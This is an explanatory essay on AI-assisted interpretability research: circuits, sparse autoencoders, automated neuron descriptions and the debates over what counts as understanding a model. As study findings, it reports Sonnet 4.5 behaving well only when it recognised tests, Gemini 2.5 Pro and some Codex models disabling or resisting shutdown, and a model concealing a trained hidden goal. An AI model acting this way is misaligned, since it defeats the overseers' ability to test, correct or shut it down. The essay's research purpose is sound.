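# Whether AI-assisted research can speed up our understanding of AI systems

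## How researchers study AI systems, and where AI can help

In AI-assisted research on AI systems, researchers use artificial intelligence, today mostly language models, to find out how other AI systems work and why they behave as they do. They have language models describe the parts of neural networks, run experiments on the networks, search them for hidden behaviour and test corrections. Researchers use AI for this work because human effort is in short supply. The companies that build the most capable models cannot explain most of what those models do, and skilled people need a long time to explain even a small part of it.

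A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It does this with a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on numbers called weights. Developers choose the shape of the network and the training procedure, but they don't write the weights themselves. The procedure adjusts the weights repeatedly to improve the predictions. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) puts the number of weights in the billions and describes the result as a web of connections "that no human can easily decipher".

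The developers of a neural network can inspect every weight and repeat every calculation. But *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, by Anthropic (the company behind the Claude models), explains that they don't know why these calculations produce the behaviour they see. This makes it hard for Anthropic to diagnose a model's failures, fix them, or certify that the model is safe.

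### One sentence, taken apart

Most people would complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, does the same. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain this one behaviour from end to end. Across 100,000 sentences with the same structure but random names, places and objects, the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A simple procedure would give the right answer. It would find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one left over. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether the network follows a procedure like this, and which parts of the network carry it out.

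The smallest part of the network to study is a neuron, a single unit that outputs one number, its activation, for each token. In the example sentence, every neuron has one activation at "Mary", another at "store", and so on. Guessing what a neuron represents from the text where its activation is high often fails. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in an open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that responds both to a prompt about a password-cracking program and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's effect on the output shows what these prompts have in common. In both cases, it pushes the model towards the word "John", which is also part of the program's name, John the Ripper.

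Researchers found so many neurons that respond to seemingly unrelated things that much of the field stopped using the neuron as the unit of study. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding". The favoured explanation is superposition, the idea that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts. On this view, researchers need to look for features, which are patterns of activity that each stand for something describable, such as a topic, a grammatical role, or the fact that a name has already occurred.

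To extract features, researchers train a second model, a sparse autoencoder. At a chosen point in the network it takes the list of activations, x, and rewrites it as a sum:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern, and the a's give the strength of each pattern at the current token. The dictionary of patterns is large, but nearly all the a's are zero for any one token. Training pushes the autoencoder to rebuild x accurately from as few patterns as possible. Researchers then read the texts in which a pattern is active and try to name it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses such features to study GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John sentences. These sentences are convenient because the model gets some of them wrong, and because the right answer is a single token, which makes scoring easy.

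Researchers may have given up on interpreting individual neurons too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition, and estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in one recent language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai responded with measurements of 23 open models. Within the model families tested, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. So even if every neuron turns out to be interpretable, researchers would have more neurons to interpret in a larger model.

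Labels for single parts explain little until researchers work out how the parts fit together. A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out one identifiable task. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found consists of 26 attention heads, which are components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Its three main groups match the recipe. At the second "John", one group signals that the name has occurred before. A second group passes this signal to the end of the sentence and turns the last group's attention away from both Johns. The last group, the "name movers", still attends to Mary and copies that name to the output.

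The evidence for all this comes from interventions, in which researchers change or switch off part of a network to see what its behaviour depends on. The crude way to switch off a head is to set its output to zero, but the rest of the network may rely on that output's usual level, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way. They instead replaced the head's output with its average over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names. This preserves information about the grammar but removes information about which name repeats. To find the name movers, they altered each head's direct path to the output, one head at a time, and measured how far the model's preference for "Mary" fell.

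When the researchers switched off the name movers, other heads that do not normally copy names took over, so a part can matter a great deal even though removing it changes little. A few heads make the correct answer less likely. The study also did not examine the network's neurons, although GPT-2 small can no longer do the task when all the layers of neurons after the first are switched off. So this study, one of the field's best-known successes, only partly explains how a small model handles one kind of sentence.

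### Looking inside and watching from outside

Wang and colleagues were doing interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network and how it produces the network's behaviour. Researchers can also study a model's behaviour without looking inside. They could give GPT-2 small thousands of Mary-and-John sentences, reverse the order of the names, add a third person, and count the mistakes. That would show when the model fails, but not why. Behavioural research on larger models includes tests of this kind, audits (searches for conduct that a model's developers did not intend or do not know about) and training experiments, in which researchers change the training and see what changes in the model. Anthropic's *Alignment* describes a team that tests Claude under a broad range of circumstances; in October 2026 it published examples of unintended actions by Claude during evaluations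 and the company's own use.

Behavioural work takes fewer resources and needs no theory of the network, but a model's outputs, including its statements about itself, may not match what happens inside it. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude was asked how it had added 36 and 59, and it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Inside the network, however, one path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. The article also mentions an earlier study in which researchers trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal. The model was reluctant to disclose the goal when asked directly, but features inside the model revealed it.

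Researchers may also be able to see less of a model's reasoning from the outside. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that recent Claude models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining networks and towards safety problems in current models.

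Researchers often combine the two approaches. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied models that had been trained to have hidden behaviours. They compared each neuron with its counterpart in the original model and used the differences to help an auditor identify those behaviours. In parts of that work, a Claude agent chose which neurons to look at.

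### The steps of a study

In a 2025 article, Anthropic said that reading a circuit by hand takes a few hours for a prompt of only tens of words, and suggested that AI might help with longer prompts. The help would come from an AI agent, a language model that plans, uses tools, runs code and acts on the results over many steps. An agent can contribute more to some steps of the research than to others.

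*Choosing a question.* Wang and colleagues picked their task because it is linguistically meaningful and can be done by a procedure that a person can follow. An agent could propose hundreds of candidate questions, but somebody has to judge which are worth answering. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* argues that interpretability lends itself to automation because a program can score progress by testing whether a new method helps predict a model's behaviour on tasks that weren't used to develop the method. But nobody can specify the score in advance for a question such as what it would mean for a model to seek power, because the research consists of finding the right definition.

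Agents can help form hypotheses by drawing on a large literature for possible mechanisms. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez proposes a system in which a doctor objects to a diagnosis and an agent uses the objection to guess which model components hold the faulty assumption. The paper is a research agenda, and the system does not yet exist.

*Designing and running the experiment.* This step is the closest to everyday software work. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and an ordinary program can test them one after another. The agent writes that program, fixes it when it crashes, and uses the results to decide which test to run next.

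*Interpreting the results.* "Name mover" is a human interpretation of a table of numbers. Since 2023, researchers have used language models to write such interpretations for neurons. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a model to translate a network's activations directly into sentences. The output is fluent whether or not it is correct. For the neuron that promotes "John", the automated description of when it activates does not mention John.

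A good check is an experiment that could show the explanation to be wrong. If the name movers copy names, their output should favour whatever name they attend to, not only the names in the test sentences. Wang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 samples, and the attended name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. An agent can run such a check, but it may already know the published answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a description of the Mary-and-John circuit by OpenAI's GPT-5. The description names the main groups of heads and cites the literature, but it contains two errors. It credits the discovery to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues worked at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley, and it describes the middle group as lowering the score of "John" directly, whereas the original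 study found that this group redirects the attention of other heads. An agent that remembers this much could "rediscover" the circuit without learning anything from its experiments.

*Communicating.* Agents draft reports and charts with ease. The limit here is the number of people with time to read them closely.

### Where the idea came from

OpenAI developed the proposal to hand this work to AI as part of its research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) stated the goal of building an AI system aligned well enough to help solve the remaining alignment problems. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team to pursue that goal, led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, with 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The team had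 four years to solve the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It planned to do this by building a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and running it at great scale.

The plan called for automated searches for problematic behaviour and problematic internals. The team would also train misaligned models on purpose to confirm that its methods caught them. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, when both leaders left, but interest in building an automated researcher continued.

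In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike expected AI to take over research task by task rather than replace one employee after another. Some tasks would be ordinary engineering, such as writing the code for an experiment, running it and reading the results. Others would be specific to alignment, including choosing what to work on. Leike thought these were harder to automate and more valuable, because experts disagree about which directions are promising.

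### Three claims

Discussions of automated research often run together three claims that need different evidence.

A single good demonstration is enough to show that AI can do a particular research task. An agent might write working code for an intervention, or describe a neuron well enough to predict when it will fire, but this doesn't show that AI can do the rest of the study.

**AI makes understanding grow faster.** For this claim, every step of the research counts, including the steps people still do. Leike told Filan that 99% or 99.9% of tasks would have to be automated to get a lot of work out of the system, because the work left to people limits the gain. If AI takes over a share f of the researchers' work and does it in negligible time, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f). Automating half the work therefore doubles output, automating 90% multiplies it by ten, and automating 99%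 multiplies it by a hundred. If people also have to check the AI's results, and checking takes a tenth as long as the whole job used to take, the gain at 90% automation drops from tenfold to fivefold, and checking becomes half of what people do. Output can also overstate the gain in understanding, since a thousand wrong descriptions of neurons would add to output without improving understanding.

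**Faster understanding makes AI progress faster.** The reasoning is that developers who know why a model fails can build a better one. In Barez's agenda, an agent traces an error to particular components and changes them permanently, which improves the model. If better models then did better research, they would create a feedback loop, with each improvement speeding up the next. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors.

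AI research could also speed up without any gain in understanding, because an agent that can run interpretability experiments can probably run experiments on making models more capable. In a March 2022 post quoted in *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, Leike granted that a system able to help with alignment might be close to one that speeds up AI progress more than alignment progress, since the daily work in the two fields is so similar. Leike later gave Filan two reasons to worry less. Large training runs take months, so a better method does not immediately produce a better model. And far more people already worked on making AI capable than on aligning it, so if automation helped both groups equally, the smaller one would gain more. The second argument assumes that the two kinds of work are equally easy to automate, which is hard to reconcile with Leike's view that alignment-specific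 tasks are harder to automate.

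## What counts as understanding an AI system

Whether AI speeds up understanding depends on what researchers count as understanding. The word can mean being able to predict what a model will do, explain how it does it, change it, or see why it behaves as it does. Researchers test these abilities differently and can succeed at one while failing at the others.

### Prediction, explanation, control and grasp

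Understanding a model can mean being able to predict what it will do with inputs that nobody has tried on it yet. To test this, researchers write down predictions for a held-out set of inputs and then run the model. The predictions also need a baseline for comparison. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests asking whether an explanation gives more information about the model's behaviour than the prompt alone does. Anyone who reads English can guess that GPT-2 small will complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", but predicting which sentences of this kind it gets wrong requires knowledge of the model.

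A mechanistic explanation identifies which parts of the network produce a behaviour, and how. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi require such explanations to be causal and falsifiable, so an experiment must be able to prove them wrong. That experiment is usually an intervention. For example, if one pattern of activity makes a model refuse harmful requests, the model should answer those requests once researchers remove the pattern.

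*Control* is the ability to change a model's behaviour as intended. To test for it, a researcher makes the change, then checks that the targeted behaviour has changed and that the model's other behaviour has not been affected.

A person grasps a behaviour when they see why it happens. The philosophers of science Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed a criterion for this that does not depend on how anybody feels. Scientists can understand a phenomenon if they have a theory of it whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without doing the exact calculations. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) adopts this criterion. Suppose the sentence about the store began with Mary, John and Anna, and John again gave somebody a drink. A person who has grasped the procedure of discarding the repeated name can work out, without running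 the model, that its prediction should now be split between Mary and Anna.

A criterion like this is useful because the feeling of understanding is poor evidence that someone understands. Messeri and Crockett (2024) warn in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* that AI tools can leave scientists believing they understand more than they do.

### Having one without the others

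In 2025 researchers at Anthropic managed to control a behaviour that they could not explain. Their model Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of the company's alignment tests, but only because it had become good at recognising tests. The researchers took a single pair of contrasting prompts, computed the difference between the activations they produced, and subtracted that pattern while the model ran. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team uses the case to argue that partial understanding can be enough. The team also notes that the subtracted pattern might have carried concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would have caused some of the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal. The team doubts that this happened, but being able to control the behaviour is not enough to rule it out.

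The same team explained a behaviour of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without looking inside the model. Gemini was solving a series of maths problems and learned that asking for the next one would trigger its shutdown. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini always complied. The explanation had correctly predicted what would change the behaviour, but it did not hold for every other model. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

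Knowing a mechanism can also lead people to make wrong predictions. Someone who knew only that the name movers copy "Mary" to the output would expect GPT-2 small to fail without them, but other heads take over. Being able to read a model's features doesn't guarantee good predictions either. The DeepMind team expected a classifier built on a sparse autoencoder's features to cope better with unfamiliar data, since people could see what it relied on, but it mostly did not.

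### Four hard cases

Suppose an AI system has written a correct description of every neuron in a large model, but nobody has read the descriptions. Anthropic pointed out in 2023 that large language models have millions of neurons and probably far more features, and asked how anyone could hope to understand so many. The physicist Steven Weinberg, quoted in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008), made the related point that a computer tracking every molecule in a glass of water would leave physicists with a "mountain of computer tape" and no way to find the turbulence or the temperature in it.

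*Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses a theory that treats understanding as the compression of information. A list with an entry for every neuron compresses very little, so under this theory it would provide little understanding. Stuart observes in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* that standing in an archive does not make a person understand history.

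The archive of descriptions still has some value. Dellsén (2021) argues in *Understanding scientific progress* that science progresses when scientists publish results that make it possible for anyone to understand more. On that account, publishing the descriptions is already progress. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) would call it only potential progress until people can explain, criticise and build on the findings. The difference matters for measuring a speed-up because AI can fill an archive much faster than people can use it.

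Machine learning has plenty of training methods that work for unknown reasons, and automated trial and error can produce more. In weak-to-strong training, for example, where a weaker model supervises a stronger one, a method can raise the score before anybody knows why. Heidari and Mohseni note that doctors similarly used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it worked, and still use lithium that way. They would allow such treatments as long as the scientific record labels them "verified" and not "understood".

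The comparison with medicine makes unexplained AI methods look slightly more reliable than they are. Human bodies change little from one decade to the next, so old medical trials remain informative, but developers replace their AI models within months. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, compares relying on unexplained methods to fixing software by switching settings on and off until it runs. The fix may hold for a long time, but the user cannot tell which later change will break it.

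Krenn and colleagues imagine an oracle that correctly predicts every physics experiment and every chemical reaction, and think that scientists would still want to know how it does so. Such an oracle already exists for AI systems, because a copy of a model, run with the same settings, predicts the original perfectly. Someone with the copy can therefore predict the model perfectly without knowing anything about how it works.

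Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that people can learn from a predictor they do not understand. She separates understanding how a model works from using the model to understand something else. Her simplest example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coin stand for two groups of people on a checkerboard, and a coin moves when more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. The board ends up segregated. Without knowing how a programmer implemented the rule, people can learn from this that mild preferences could be enough to divide a city. For years, however, they lacked evidence that the preferences of real residents had this effect. Sullivan calls such a lack of evidence "link uncertainty", and thinks it limits understanding more than the opacity of the model does.

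Her argument suggests experiments that researchers can run with the oracle. If changing one word in a prompt reverses the oracle's forecast, they can make the same change in the target model's prompt and see whether its behaviour reverses too. Enough of these experiments would show what the behaviour depends on, but not how the target's network produces it. To learn that, researchers have to examine the internal workings of the oracle, the target model, or both.

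An explanation of a neuron may fit all the text researchers tested it on and still be wrong about rare inputs they left out. testingthewaters raises this worry about recent evidence that most neurons are interpretable, and suggests trying gibberish, patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, strange tokens known to trigger odd behaviour, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training.

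Such an explanation may still amount to understanding, because understanding comes in degrees. According to Dellsén, a person understands something if they grasp a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of what depends on what. For example, an object of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, pulled a distance x from its resting position, accelerates at a = −kx/m when released. The formula shows that the acceleration depends on the object's mass but not its volume. It ignores friction, so it is strictly false of any real spring. People who grasp it still understand springs better than people who don't, and adding friction improves the model further.

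An explanation of a model's behavior on ordinary text can be valuable in the same way if its users know where it stops working. In safety research, however, rare failures can matter more than their frequency suggests, because attackers look for them. The usual tests also miss some failures. The DeepMind team points out that a lie detector could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception entirely if it reacts only when a model writes that it should lie.

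### If only an AI understands

Suppose an AI agent works out how another model behaves, and predicts and repairs it, but cannot convey any of this to a person. Philosophers have given reasons to count this as understanding and reasons to think it would not be enough.

De Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, describes understanding as the ability to use a theory to generate predictions, and argues that the crucial condition is whether the theory is intelligible to its users, more than whether it is true. A machine might have that ability, which is a reason to count it as understanding. The Brain Inspired podcast interview *BI 225 Henk De Regt* notes that this kind of understanding does not require subjective awareness. According to Radboud University's *New publication on Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Understanding*, De Regt and three colleagues have proposed a common benchmark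 for humans and machines.

Humphreys adds that science already goes beyond what people can follow. He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know everything about it that bears on whether to believe the result. It is essentially opaque if that person, by nature, could never know all of this. Most large computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans, and scientists use them anyway. Humphreys argues that in a growing number of fields the best authority is no longer human, and that a theory of knowledge that considers only human knowers is out of date.

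Heidari and Mohseni argue that an AI's understanding would not add to human understanding, which they consider an indispensable aim of science, even if AI were better than people at every core scientific task. They do not deny that an AI could understand. Scientists have always depended on experts, but other people can question human experts and hold them to account. When only an AI understands something, the rest of the community has only the AI's testimony. They give three reasons why this is a loss: understanding is worth having for its own sake, a society cannot decide about things it cannot contest, and people need understanding to notice and correct failures, including those of the systems they rely on.

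For research on AI, the need to catch failures is the most pressing of these reasons. People study a model because they do not know whether to trust it. If only another AI understands the model, perhaps one trained by the same company on much of the same data, people still have to work out whether to trust that second AI. Heidari and Mohseni concede that this reason would matter less if people could verify that AI systems were reliable and had the right aims.

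People don't have to follow every step themselves. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, their computer checked more cases than a person could survey, and mathematicians argued about whether this was a proof. Heidari and Mohseni say that mathematicians came to accept it partly because humans had designed the strategy and could understand the program that did the checking. People could come to accept an AI agent's work on another model for similar reasons. An AI may well understand something in de Regt's sense, but its understanding helps people judge a model only when it produces claims they can test.

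### Reverse-engineering or useful answers

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much of a model they should try to understand. The ambitious aim is to reverse-engineer the whole network. In 2025 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared it to building a highly accurate MRI scanner that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. The same year, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the field's founders, told the interviewer Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the project was probably dead.

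Nanda's team set out its alternative in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had spent much of 2024 trying to reduce the error of sparse autoencoders, but afterwards could not say how useful a smaller error was or how small it had to be. Some of the error showed no sign of going away, and models had begun to act over many steps with tools, which made their behaviour harder to trace. The team concluded that near-complete reverse-engineering was still far out of reach and that researchers could do useful work without it.

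The DeepMind team now recommends that every project have a "proxy task", an objective test on current models that tracks progress towards a larger goal. In one task, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who do not know the goal try to discover it. In another, researchers look for the smallest change to a prompt that stops a model from acting deceptively. The team also advises trying the simplest methods first, including ones that ignore the network's internals. The team says that Lindsey's team at Anthropic works in a fairly similar way, but that Lindsey finds proxy tasks more useful as a final check than as a guide during the research.

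Gao answered the DeepMind team within days and gave two reasons for keeping the ambitious aim. Some questions about a model, such as whether it is secretly working against its developers, may be very hard to settle from the outside. Future systems will also differ from present ones, so researchers need to know why a method works if they want warning before it fails. As evidence of progress, Gao reported that his team's newer circuits need about half a dozen neurons and attention channels for behaviours roughly as complex as the Mary-and-John task, whose circuit has 26 whole heads with 64 channels each. But the team got these circuits from models it had trained from scratch to be easier to interpret. Gao also admitted that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests his side has devised.

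A commenter under Gao's post questioned whether full understanding is a coherent goal. Nobody can hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Answering one question at a time does not solve this problem, because being certain of an answer requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it.

The pragmatic approach has critics too. One commenter on the DeepMind post doubted that Newton or Darwin could have named the practical benefits of their theories in advance. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that researchers who must beat simple methods on a task will keep whatever raises the score, whether or not it explains anything.

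DeepMind's team and Gao disagree less than the slogans suggest. The team does not want ambitious work to stop, and Gao agrees that the field needs measurable results. For now, researchers can answer particular questions and score the answers, but no one can yet say what a complete account of a large model would look like, so it makes sense to measure progress by the questions answered. Gao's argument is a reason to record how widely each answer applies, because an answer that holds for today's model may fail for its successor.

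Understanding an AI system means having reliable answers to questions about it that people can check and act on. An answer is reliable if it holds, within limits researchers can state, on inputs that weren't used to produce it. People can check it if they can run an experiment that might refute it, without trusting the AI that supplied it. They can act on it if it helps them decide, for example, whether to retrain the model or delay its release. The explanation of Gemini's resistance to shutdown meets these criteria for that model and setting, although nobody looked inside the network. Unread descriptions of neurons, however many there are, count as understanding only once somebody uses them to answer a question.

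## Using AI to describe the parts of a neural network

In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4, then the company's strongest model, describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. A person spending ten minutes on each neuron would need about 25 working years to do this, and someone else would then have to check the results. The OpenAI team also automated the checking, and later projects have refined the team's method.

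### Explain, simulate, score

A program first runs a large amount of text through the network and picks out the passages where a neuron's activation is highest. One language model, the explainer, reads these passages with the activation written next to each token and sums up what the neuron responds to, for example "places in Colorado". A second model, the simulator, gets this description and some passages without their activations, and predicts the activation at every token. The program then calculates the correlation between the real activations, a, and the predicted ones, p:

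r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²]

Here ā and p̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and a score near 0 means the description didn't help predict them.

Suppose the real activations for "the old Denver airport" are 0, 0, 8 and 1, and the simulator predicts 0, 1, 9 and 0. The averages are 2.25 and 2.5. The top of the fraction is 49.5 and the bottom is about 50.5, so the score is about 0.98. Predictions of 0, 10, 90 and 0 would score the same, because correlation measures how closely the patterns match, regardless of scale.

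A low score is hard to interpret because the description may be wrong, the simulator may have applied a good description badly, or the neuron may do something that no short description fits. A high score can also mislead, because the neuron may have a second use that the test barely covers. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study by the interpretability company Goodfire, lists a neuron for "Colorado" with a rare second use for "Tornado". Suppose such a neuron also reaches 8 at "tornado", where the simulator predicts 0 because the description mentions only Colorado. The score stays at 0.98 if the test passages never mention a tornado, but drops to 0.57 if "tornado" is added to the four tokens above.

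Even if a larger sample includes a counterexample, missing it barely lowers the score. Suppose that, across 10,000 tokens, the neuron's activation is 8 on 100 Colorado words and one "tornado", and 0 on the rest. A simulator that gets everything right except "tornado" scores 0.995, so researchers could have the counterexample in their data and never notice it. The explainer is also likely to miss it, since it is given only a few of the passages that activate the neuron most strongly. Some neurons have more than one extra use, and *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) shows one that activates on six unrelated sequences of words.

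The 2023 results were poor even by this lenient test. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 descriptions scored at least 0.8, about a third of one percent. Cammarata, who started the project, recalls that about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the project's most generous measure. The neurons themselves were probably part of the problem, along with the model describing them. In the same year, Anthropic had a person rate the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got a 0 because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

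### Agents that test rival descriptions

A language model that is shown only the passages that activate a feature most strongly can base its description on the wrong thing they have in common. For example, a feature in one of Google's Gemma 2 models was active in passages about fixing computers. A language model described it as expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology and troubleshooting, but the feature was mainly responding to informal French.

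*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents an agent that can catch such mistakes by experiment. The agent keeps several rival descriptions of the same feature. For each one, it writes 12 passages that should activate the feature if the description is right and 12 similar passages that should not, and runs them all through the network. It then ranks the descriptions using seven measures. Several measure how cleanly the activations separate the two sets of passages, and one is a rating by a language model. The agent looks at where a description did worst, revises it and tests again. In the French case, all four revisions mentioned French and ranked above the original.

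For another feature, the descriptions "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research" did about equally well, so the agent reported both and marked the feature as having more than one use.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared the original descriptions with up to four rounds of revision. A revised description ranked first for 64% of 1,600 features with GPT-4o mini, 79% of 300 features with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 83% of 60 features with Claude 4 Sonnet. These win rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because if an original competed with four equally good revisions, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that the improvement usually comes in the first or second round, when there are fewer revisions and one is less likely to win by chance. But the agent also writes separate test passages for each description, so a narrower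 description gets a narrower test. A fairer comparison would score the original and one final revision on the same unseen text.

This procedure can still miss the tornado. An agent challenging "places in Colorado" would probably write about places in Utah or New Mexico. It would have no reason to write about the weather unless one of the rival descriptions mentioned it.

### Goodfire's study of a current model

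Tigges and colleagues used agents to describe neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model is a "mixture of experts", in which a router chooses a few blocks of neurons, called experts, to process each token while the other experts stay idle. The agents ran experiments on the neurons before describing them, and the researchers then tested the descriptions in several ways.

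In the detection test, a language model read a description and a passage and judged whether the neuron would fire there. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That comparison is fairly easy, because most random text has nothing to do with any particular neuron. Finding the neuron's activations in ordinary text is a different task. If a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000 and the judge is wrong 5% of the time whether or not the neuron fires, it will raise about 50 false alarms for every passage it correctly picks out.

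The simulation test is a harder test of a description. Switching off a neuron makes the model's predictions worse. The researchers replaced the neuron's real activations with ones simulated from the description alone, then measured how much of the damage this repaired. The simulation recovered 73% of the repairable damage. If switching off a neuron did 10 units of damage and 8 were repairable, the simulation would recover about 5.8. Unlike the correlation score, this test gives more weight to errors that affect the model's predictions, but it covers only strong activations.

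Agents could also use the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description based on a coincidence in the top passages would probably not allow this. The test does not show that the description is complete, since even the most extreme "Colorado" text would not reveal anything about tornadoes.

Tigges and colleagues looked for second uses directly by tracing which earlier neurons drive a neuron in different passages and which later ones use its output. They then grouped the passages by these connections. Most neurons had a single group, or one group that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. This method doesn't require anyone to guess the second use in advance, but the passages have to include it.

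All these results are best for strong activations, so it matters whether the model also relies on weak ones. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero for each token. The model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by 2.9%. They conclude that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is in the top or bottom 3% of its range.

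Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, warned that loss is a misleading measure, so a rise of 2.9% may be less reassuring than it sounds. He was writing about sparse autoencoders, which also replace a network's activity with a simplified version. A simplification that captured only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, might raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit. Average loss can also hide damage concentrated in a few places. If the whole increase fell on one token in a hundred, and those tokens were otherwise typical, the loss on them would almost quadruple. Those tokens could include the rare behaviour that safety researchers worry about.

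The 92.2% figure also excludes the "shared expert", a block that processes every token, which Goodfire left unchanged. inneratom-ai calculated that with this block included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, compared with 7.8% in the chosen experts alone. If all the neurons are ranked together, keeping 12% is enough to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. Most activations are still dispensable by this measure, but somewhat fewer than 92.2%.

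### The dispute over whether neurons are legible

If neurons mix unrelated concepts at random, better AI agents for describing them will not help much, because a random mixture has no concise description. Cammarata used to think neurons normally did this, and he explains why he changed his mind in his October 2026 essay.

The most famous example of such a mixture is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports Cammarata's new explanation that the neuron responds to a V shape that both share. Cammarata also retrained the network with architectural changes designed to help deep networks learn, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100%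 in the new version.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining oddities to "recursive generalization". A neuron first detects one thing, then comes to detect others during training, each related to the one before. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Somebody who saw only the finished neuron might think its uses were unrelated. Even "tornado" may have been added this way, since it ends in the same letters as "Colorado".

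Cammarata's estimate that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job comes from audits of Qwen3-32B, another open model. About 7% more have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He calls the audits preliminary and says the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as a single job. For instance, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump, which could be counted as one job or three.

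Anthropic's work supports part of his case in a different way. A neuron affects the rest of the network only by adding a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. In the first part of their study, Shone and Dunlap therefore looked at what neurons contribute as well as what makes them fire. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled, and that its contribution keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. The "John" neuron, for example, responds to very different prompts but contributes the same thing each time.

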